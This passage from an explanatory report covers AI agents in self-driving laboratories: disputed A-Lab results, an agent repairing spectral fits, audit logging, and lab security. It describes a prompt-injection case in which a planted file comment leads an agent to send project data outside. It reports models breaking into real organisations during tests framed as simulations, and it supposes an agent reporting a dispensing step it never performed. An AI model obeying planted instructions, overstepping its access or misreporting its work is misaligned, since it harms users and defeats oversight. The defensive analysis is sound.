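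Their other main objection concerned disorder. A prediction may place two metals in alternating positions in a crystal, while in the real powder the metals may share those positions at random. Both versions have the same overall composition and most of the same diffraction peaks, and often only a few weak extra peaks reveal the order. If the software ignores those peaks, it can report the predicted compound when the powder is a known disordered material. Leeman and colleagues thought this was likely for about two thirds of the claimed successes.

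The A-Lab's team responded in 2026 with a correction in *Nature*. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, addresses both the identification of the structures and the claims of novelty. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a reanalysis found the original conclusion correct for 36 of 40 reported successes and inconclusive for the other four. The corrected success rate is 63% (36 of 57 targets), compared with 71% (41 of 58) in the original 2023 paper. If all four inconclusive compounds turned out to be right, the rate would be 70%.

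In the correction, the team also narrows "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, conceding much of the critics' argument about novelty, since a compound can be missing from the platform's data even though chemists made it decades ago. The two sides still disagree widely about the identifications, and the correction comes from the same team that made the original claim. Outside chemists could test the identifications by remaking the disputed compounds and measuring them with a method more sensitive to disorder.

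None of this suggests that the robots worked badly. But when an agent plans the next experiment, a wrong identification can do more damage than a jammed rack, because the work continues from the error instead of stopping. A laboratory should therefore store the measured pattern, the fit and the name of the compound as separate records, so that anyone who later improves the analysis can start from the original pattern without making the powder again.

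### Repairing an analysis or returning no value

Automated analysis can also fail visibly, and someone then has to decide whether to adjust it or give up on the measurement. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026) gave this decision to an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used measurements of how much light passed through 203 thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. A self-driving laboratory had grown the films in an earlier project.

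They wanted to measure the Urbach energy, which describes how sharply a material begins to absorb light as photon energy rises. A low value usually means a better crystal. Just below the absorption edge, the logarithm of the absorption should rise linearly with photon energy, and the Urbach energy is 1 divided by the slope. A fixed Python script finds the edge, fits a line in a narrow window below it, and accepts the fit if the window contains at least eight points, the slope is positive and R² is at least 0.995. If the fit fails, the script tries wider windows up to a limit.

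The script returned a value for 183 films and failed for 20. The agent examined every spectrum and kept all 183 values. For the failures, it could change a few existing settings, such as the position of the window or the minimum R², and rerun the script up to three times. It could not change the data or the definition of the Urbach energy, and the window had to stay at the absorption edge. These rules make it harder to keep adjusting the analysis until some fit passes by luck.

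The agent recovered 16 of the 20 values. Nine needed only a lower R² threshold, between 0.989 and 0.994, and four needed both a lower threshold and a shifted window. Two needed only a shifted window, and one needed a different window width. For the film sample 75, moving the upper end of the window by 0.02 electronvolts (eV) gave an Urbach energy of 519 millielectronvolts. Similar windows gave values up to 558, about 7% higher, so the record should include that spread in the uncertainty.

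For the other four films, the agent returned NaN ("not a number"), a standard code for a missing value. One of them, sample 11, had no single clear absorption edge, only broad shoulders and several changes of slope. The script had still reported an edge by extending a straight line about 0.64 eV beyond the data it had fitted. The agent tried the permitted adjustments, found no straight section it could justify using, and stopped.

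The option to return no value matters because the next experiment depends on the result. In the original project, software used the Urbach energy to choose the conditions for growing the next film. If it treated a failed analysis as zero, the worst film would look like the best, and the laboratory would grow more films like it. A plausible guess would be harder to notice and could distort the software's choices for longer.

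Silently leaving the film out of the data causes a different problem, because the software might choose the same bad conditions again. If the value is explicitly marked as missing, the laboratory can repeat the measurement, try another method or count the conditions as a failure under a rule set in advance. A person can review the case later without holding up the other experiments.

The study is weaker evidence that the 16 recovered values are correct. Wakabayashi and Ogawa report no independent measurement of them, so "recovered" means the agent judged the new fit sound. A fixed rule that lowered the threshold to 0.989 might have produced several of the same values without a language model, although it would not have checked whether the spectrum had a clear edge. The agent also worked on archived data, so the study doesn't show whether its decisions would have led to better films.

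Wakabayashi and Ogawa acknowledge that they did not test whether the agent can catch an analysis that finishes but returns a wrong value. The A-Lab dispute is about this kind of error. An agent that accepts all 183 values may be judging them well, or it may be accepting almost anything the script returns. A useful test would add spectra with known errors that still pass the script's checks.

### Audit logs and provenance

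To investigate a disputed result, people need an audit log, a record of what happened in the order it happened. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends keeping:

- the approved design and what the equipment actually carried out;
- the identity of each sample and the state of each calibration;
- the versions of the software and drivers;
- every change of settings, failure, approval and revision of the analysis.

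If the experiment used a public database, the log should also record the data version. It should include failed and rejected attempts too, such as the first dose-response curve at Carnegie Mellon.

The agent's transcript is not enough, because it contains what the model wrote and the replies it received. Suppose an agent has to add 50 microlitres of water to a plate that stands on a balance:

| What happened | Agent's transcript | Driver's log | Balance |
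|---|---|---|---|
| The robot dispensed the water | Dispensed | Command completed | 50 mg heavier |
| The tip was blocked | Dispensed | Command completed | No change |
| The agent reported a step it never requested | Dispensed | No entry | No change |
| A technician added the water by hand | No entry | No entry | 50 mg heavier |

The transcript is the same in the first three cases. The driver's log reveals the invented step, but only the balance reveals the blocked tip. The laboratory should therefore have the drivers and sensors write their own logs, with synchronised clocks, and link each entry to the tool call that caused it.

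A transcript can still help explain why an agent made a decision, but the model's stated reason may not be the real one. Wakabayashi and Ogawa's agent records a rationale for every spectrum, along with the input, script, changed settings, number of repairs, fitted interval and fit quality. Someone who doubts the rationale can rerun the script with the same settings and check the resulting value, because fixed code calculates it and the agent only chooses the settings.

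Provenance systems connect such records so that a person can trace how a result was produced. Many follow PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, which describes entities (such as a sample or a file), activities (such as a scan) and the people or software responsible for them. Such a system might link a results file to the script that generated it, the spectrum the script used and the film the instrument measured.

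In 2025, Souza and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and elsewhere introduced PROV-AGENT, which extends this standard to AI agents. It adds records of prompts, model responses and tool calls, and links them to the workflow's other steps and data. If one agent misreads a result and passes the mistake to another, a person can follow the links to see which later results depend on the mistake. PROV-AGENT builds on Flowcept, the provenance software that Zhu and colleagues list as part of INTERSECT, Oak Ridge's system for connecting experiments with supercomputers.

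Such a system records only the steps connected to it, so it can miss the same manual changes that a custody record can. For important results, the laboratory can keep part of the sample so that someone can measure it again.

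## Security and misuse of shared laboratories

Limits, approvals and logs mostly protect a laboratory against honest mistakes. Operators of a laboratory that accepts commands over a network also have to consider people who mean harm. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* traces the risk to the features that make automated biological laboratories useful. Attackers can break into the computers that direct the experiments. Remote operation gives access to people who could never enter the building, and linked instruments may be able to carry out procedures that no single machine could.

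### Outsiders, dishonest users and misled agents

An outsider who gains access can copy unpublished data, spoil experiments or use the equipment in someone else's name. A dishonest user with a valid account can conceal a harmful aim. Instructions planted in a tool description or data file can mislead an agent that works for an honest user.

The same dangerous command could come from any of them, and each defence covers only part of the problem:

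| Defence | Outsider | Dishonest user | Misled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Keep out anyone without a valid credential | Record who sent the request | No help, because the agent's identity is genuine |
| Credentials for one task | Limit what a stolen credential can do | Limit the user to the agreed work | Block actions outside the task |
| Signed descriptions | Reveal forgeries and tampering | No help | Reveal altered text, but not false text from the signer |
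| Separate networks | Confine an intruder to one part of the laboratory | Little help | Keep the agent away from equipment it doesn't need |
| Screening of requests | May catch a hazardous order from a stolen account | May catch a recognisable hazard | May catch a hazardous request |

### Identity and credentials for agents

Suppose a chemist runs five agents under her password. If one of them starts sending strange commands, the log shows only her name, and blocking her account stops all five. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, linked to the person it works for. In the proposed Lab Agent Protocol (LAP), Zhu and colleagues require every agent and every instrument's program to prove its identity cryptographically. In Jiang and colleagues' Science Context Protocol (SCP), each call carries the user's credentials and the experiment's identifier, so the hub can trace it to a user or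 an agent.

An agent that inherits all of its user's permissions can misuse all of them. For work at another laboratory, LAP instead uses short-lived credentials that cover particular operations, sample sizes and times. A simplified one might contain:

```json
{
  "agent": "diffraction-agent-3",
  "acting_for": "A. Researcher",
  "instrument": "diffractometer 1",
  "allowed": ["read_state", "powder_scan"],
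  "max_sample_mg": 50,
  "valid_from": "2026-11-20 10:00",
  "expires": "2026-11-20 12:00"
}
```

Someone who stole this credential could run powder scans until noon but couldn't use the furnace in the same room. An ordinary password whose theft goes unnoticed for four days gives the thief 96 hours of access, while this credential gives at most two. When a laboratory grants access for longer, LAP has the instrument's program check whether the laboratory has since withdrawn it.

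Some risks remain. A thief could interrupt an experiment with a false emergency stop. An attacker could also keep reserving an instrument to shut others out, although expiring leases and fair-share rules limit this. An attacker who takes over the program that represents an instrument can make it ignore credentials and report false readings. Zhu and colleagues accept that no protocol can prevent this, which leaves hardware interlocks as the last protection.

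### Instructions hidden in tools and data

Because tool results enter the same context as the user's request, a language model may follow an instruction in a data file as if the user had written it. For example, an agent summarising a collaborator's measurements might read a comment in the file with an instruction to send all the project's data to an outside address. The agent could then send the data using its own valid credentials, without anyone having broken into the laboratory.

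Such instructions can also appear in many other texts that research agents read, including MCP error messages and the notes users attach to devices in Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS). A laboratory should control who can edit those notes as strictly as it controls who can edit the driver.

Warning the model about hidden instructions may help, but restricting what an agent can do after it has read outside text is safer. The laboratory could have one agent read the collaborator's file without access to instruments or the internet. That agent would pass on only numbers and units in a fixed schema, and a second agent would plan the experiment from them. An instruction can't fit into a number-only field, though it could still pass through a free-text field, and a false number could still lead to a bad experiment. Confirmation tokens add some protection for hazardous operations because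 a misled agent can't change the settings that a person approved.

Signatures help if somebody alters a description after the laboratory has reviewed it. Staff can read version 3 of a tool's description, record its signature and set the client to refuse version 4 until someone has read it. A signature doesn't guarantee that the contents are true, so Zhu and colleagues suggest that independent testers certify whether an instrument's program enforces the limits on its signed card. An agent could then require a certified instrument for risky work.

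### Separating simulated from real equipment

When an intruder or a misled agent controls one computer, the network determines which other systems it can reach. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) lists networked building systems as a weak point of biological laboratories, because some of these systems control air pressure and containment. An agent that takes microscope images does not need access to them, so the laboratory can put them on a network that is not connected to the microscope's.

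Simulators need the same treatment. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. The models' instructions had described the setting as a simulation.

A similar mistake could easily happen in a laboratory. Programmers often give a simulated furnace the same tool names and arguments as the real one, so that they can test code in simulation and then run it on the real furnace. If the network address is wrong, a test command could go to the real furnace. Telling the agent that it is in a simulation could make matters worse, since it would have less reason to avoid a dangerous temperature.

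The network has to separate the simulation from the real instruments, regardless of the agent's instructions. The computers that run the simulation should have no route to the instruments, and the instruments should reject the simulation's credentials. Before a test, staff can try to read the real furnace's temperature from inside the simulation. If they get a reading, they should fix the network before they start the agent.

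### Who can use a cloud laboratory

Dishonest users are a particular concern at cloud laboratories, automated laboratories that customers operate remotely. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how customers use them. A customer creates a profile with personal details, an affiliation and payment information, then plans the experiment in the provider's software and may send in samples. Robots run the experiment, and the customer can often watch the data arrive and change the instructions. A provider that screens only the original order could therefore miss a harmful change made during the experiment.

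Brockmann and colleagues warn that limited screening might not deter a determined customer who can hide their identity and aims. A covert state programme could also pose as an ordinary university project. But they expect a cloud laboratory to help mainly with developing and testing a chemical or biological agent. Producing military quantities there undetected is highly unlikely, and anyone trying to make a weapon would still need critical materials, a way to spread the agent and considerable practical knowledge.

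The risk also depends on how many laboratories offer such access. A 2025 report from RAND, a US research organisation, counted 15 cloud-laboratory organisations worldwide. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, objects that most of these seem to be internal facilities, and lists only Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks as the main commercial services. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and providers work closely with customers to adapt each protocol, so someone who wanted to make a pathogen would have to answer awkward questions. The post describes contract research companies as a greater concern, because people do the laboratory work there and unusual, small-scale procedures are easier to arrange.

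These barriers may not last. In March 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened a service that lets researchers access more than 70 instruments through a web browser. A customer describes a protocol in ordinary language, and an AI agent assesses whether the equipment can run it and quotes a price. If ordering becomes fully automatic, the provider will need deliberate checks to replace the questions its staff now ask.

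### Checking customers

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a three-tier system for checking customers, modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. Their proposal concerns AI tools for designing proteins, but the reasoning also applies to laboratories. Nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do, so a filter that checks only the design will miss some hazards. Checking the customer doesn't require that prediction, but it is weaker against a qualified scientist with a harmful aim or an outsider using a scientist's account, so a laboratory still needs to check what is being ordered.

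Acelas and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do some of the work of verifying customers who order DNA. They paired 41 customer profiles with simulated orders for DNA sequences of concern and gave the verification tasks to five models and to human screeners. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to databases of publications and sanctions, passed 90% of the checks, compared with about 80% for the human screeners. With a person reviewing the model's report, the cost fell from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer.

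The results suggest that cost is a poor reason to skip customer checks. They don't show how many dishonest customers the checks would miss, because a customer with a real affiliation and a clean record can pass all of them. The study was about DNA orders, whereas a cloud laboratory would have to judge whether the customer has a good reason to run the whole experiment.

### Checking materials and procedures

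Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that a dangerous experiment on AutoDNA, the automated DNA laboratory in Shanghai, can run without faults and stay within every equipment limit. Such systems can reduce the practical skill a user needs, which helps honest researchers and may also help dishonest ones. Turner adds that the AutoDNA paper doesn't establish that novices could do dangerous work with the laboratory, and doesn't measure how much it would help them.

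*PEN-STACK* (2026) describes a set of tools for agents that design changes to genomes, including a screen that runs before any protocol leaves the system. In a test on eight designs, the screen passed four ordinary therapies, refused or flagged three known hazards, and sent the eighth, which was meant to make a pathogen spread more easily, to a person for review. The developers had used the same eight designs to specify the rules, so the result shows only that the rules work as intended. Even if the four hazardous designs had been an independent random sample, a screen that misses about half of such designs could still have caught all four.

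False alarms matter too, because harmful orders are probably very rare. If a laboratory receives 10,000 orders a year, one of them harmful, and the screen wrongly flags 1% of the rest, reviewers will see about 100 harmless orders for each harmful one. The reviewers may then start approving flagged orders without checking them properly.

Recording permissions that a researcher already has can reduce this burden. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders for hazardous sequences. A researcher who legitimately works with a controlled organism can ask their biosafety officer for a one-time exemption token. The officer approves it with a personal security key, backed by a certificate from a higher authority. SecureDNA then ignores matches to the sequences on the token, but only for that researcher's order.

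Cloud laboratories also have to screen procedures, since a customer might obtain or make a hazardous material during the experiment. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes a validation gate that tracks how materials combine from step to step and sends any procedure that would make new DNA or RNA to a screening service like SecureDNA. Gault (2026), in *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener*, built a hackathon prototype that turns a protocol into a graph of connected steps and applies rules to the whole workflow. Both are meant to catch hazards that checking reagents one at a time would miss, but neither gives evidence of how many it would catch in real orders.

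Most screening of DNA orders and customers is still optional. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) reports that it is largely voluntary across the European Economic Area. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many providers elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. For automated laboratories, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) draws attention to experiments designed in one country and carried out by robots in another. It cites a proposal for a security consortium of cloud laboratories, modelled on the one that DNA suppliers already have. Members could agree on common checks, so that a customer refused by one laboratory couldn't simply go to another.

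### One gateway or many

A shared gateway could apply those checks to every request and keep a single log. It could also detect when orders to different laboratories, each harmless alone, are dangerous in combination. SCP's hub already combines authentication, permissions and records, although its developers built it to coordinate experiments rather than to screen for misuse.

An attacker who controls a shared gateway may reach every laboratory behind it. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of a break-in during a year, the chance that at least one suffers a break-in is about 18%, and on average 0.2 laboratories are affected. If they all depend on one gateway with the same 1% chance, the average is still 0.2, but a break-in affects all 20 at once. To justify this risk, a gateway has to be much better protected than an ordinary laboratory. It is also a more tempting target,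 because its log would contain many groups' unpublished designs. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that automated research facilities will attract state and corporate spies.

The danger grows if the gateway also runs the AI system that plans the experiments. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, considers a central system that turns malicious and rewrites many customers' experiments. A shared software fault could also affect all these experiments, but a malicious system could choose the most harmful changes. Because the laboratory is far away, a knowledgeable person would be less likely to notice the problem in time to intervene. According to the review, no public service of this kind existed at the time.

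LAP avoids a central point of control. Its registry lists instruments and directs an agent to the right laboratory, which issues the credential and receives the commands. An attacker who took over the registry could hide laboratories from agents but couldn't operate their instruments. However, each laboratory has to screen its own requests, so a dishonest customer needs to find only one that doesn't. Zhu and colleagues leave open who should run a global registry and on what terms.

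Laboratories can combine the two designs. A gateway would screen each request and sign those it approves, and the laboratory would carry out a request only if it is signed and passes the laboratory's own checks. Someone who broke into the gateway could then approve a harmful order but couldn't override a local limit or a biosafety officer's refusal. SCP allows this because the server at each site enforces its own access rules. Each laboratory should also be able to disconnect from the gateway and bring running experiments to a safe stop, so that it can leave a compromised system without ruining its samples.

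A gateway can't screen requests that go elsewhere, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that a customer could use unregulated equipment outside any shared system. The forum post mentions pipetting robots for about $16,000 with open-source control software, though their owners would still need to know the biology. DNA suppliers are probably the most practical checkpoint for those users, so mandatory screening by suppliers is valuable even if every cloud laboratory checks its own customers.
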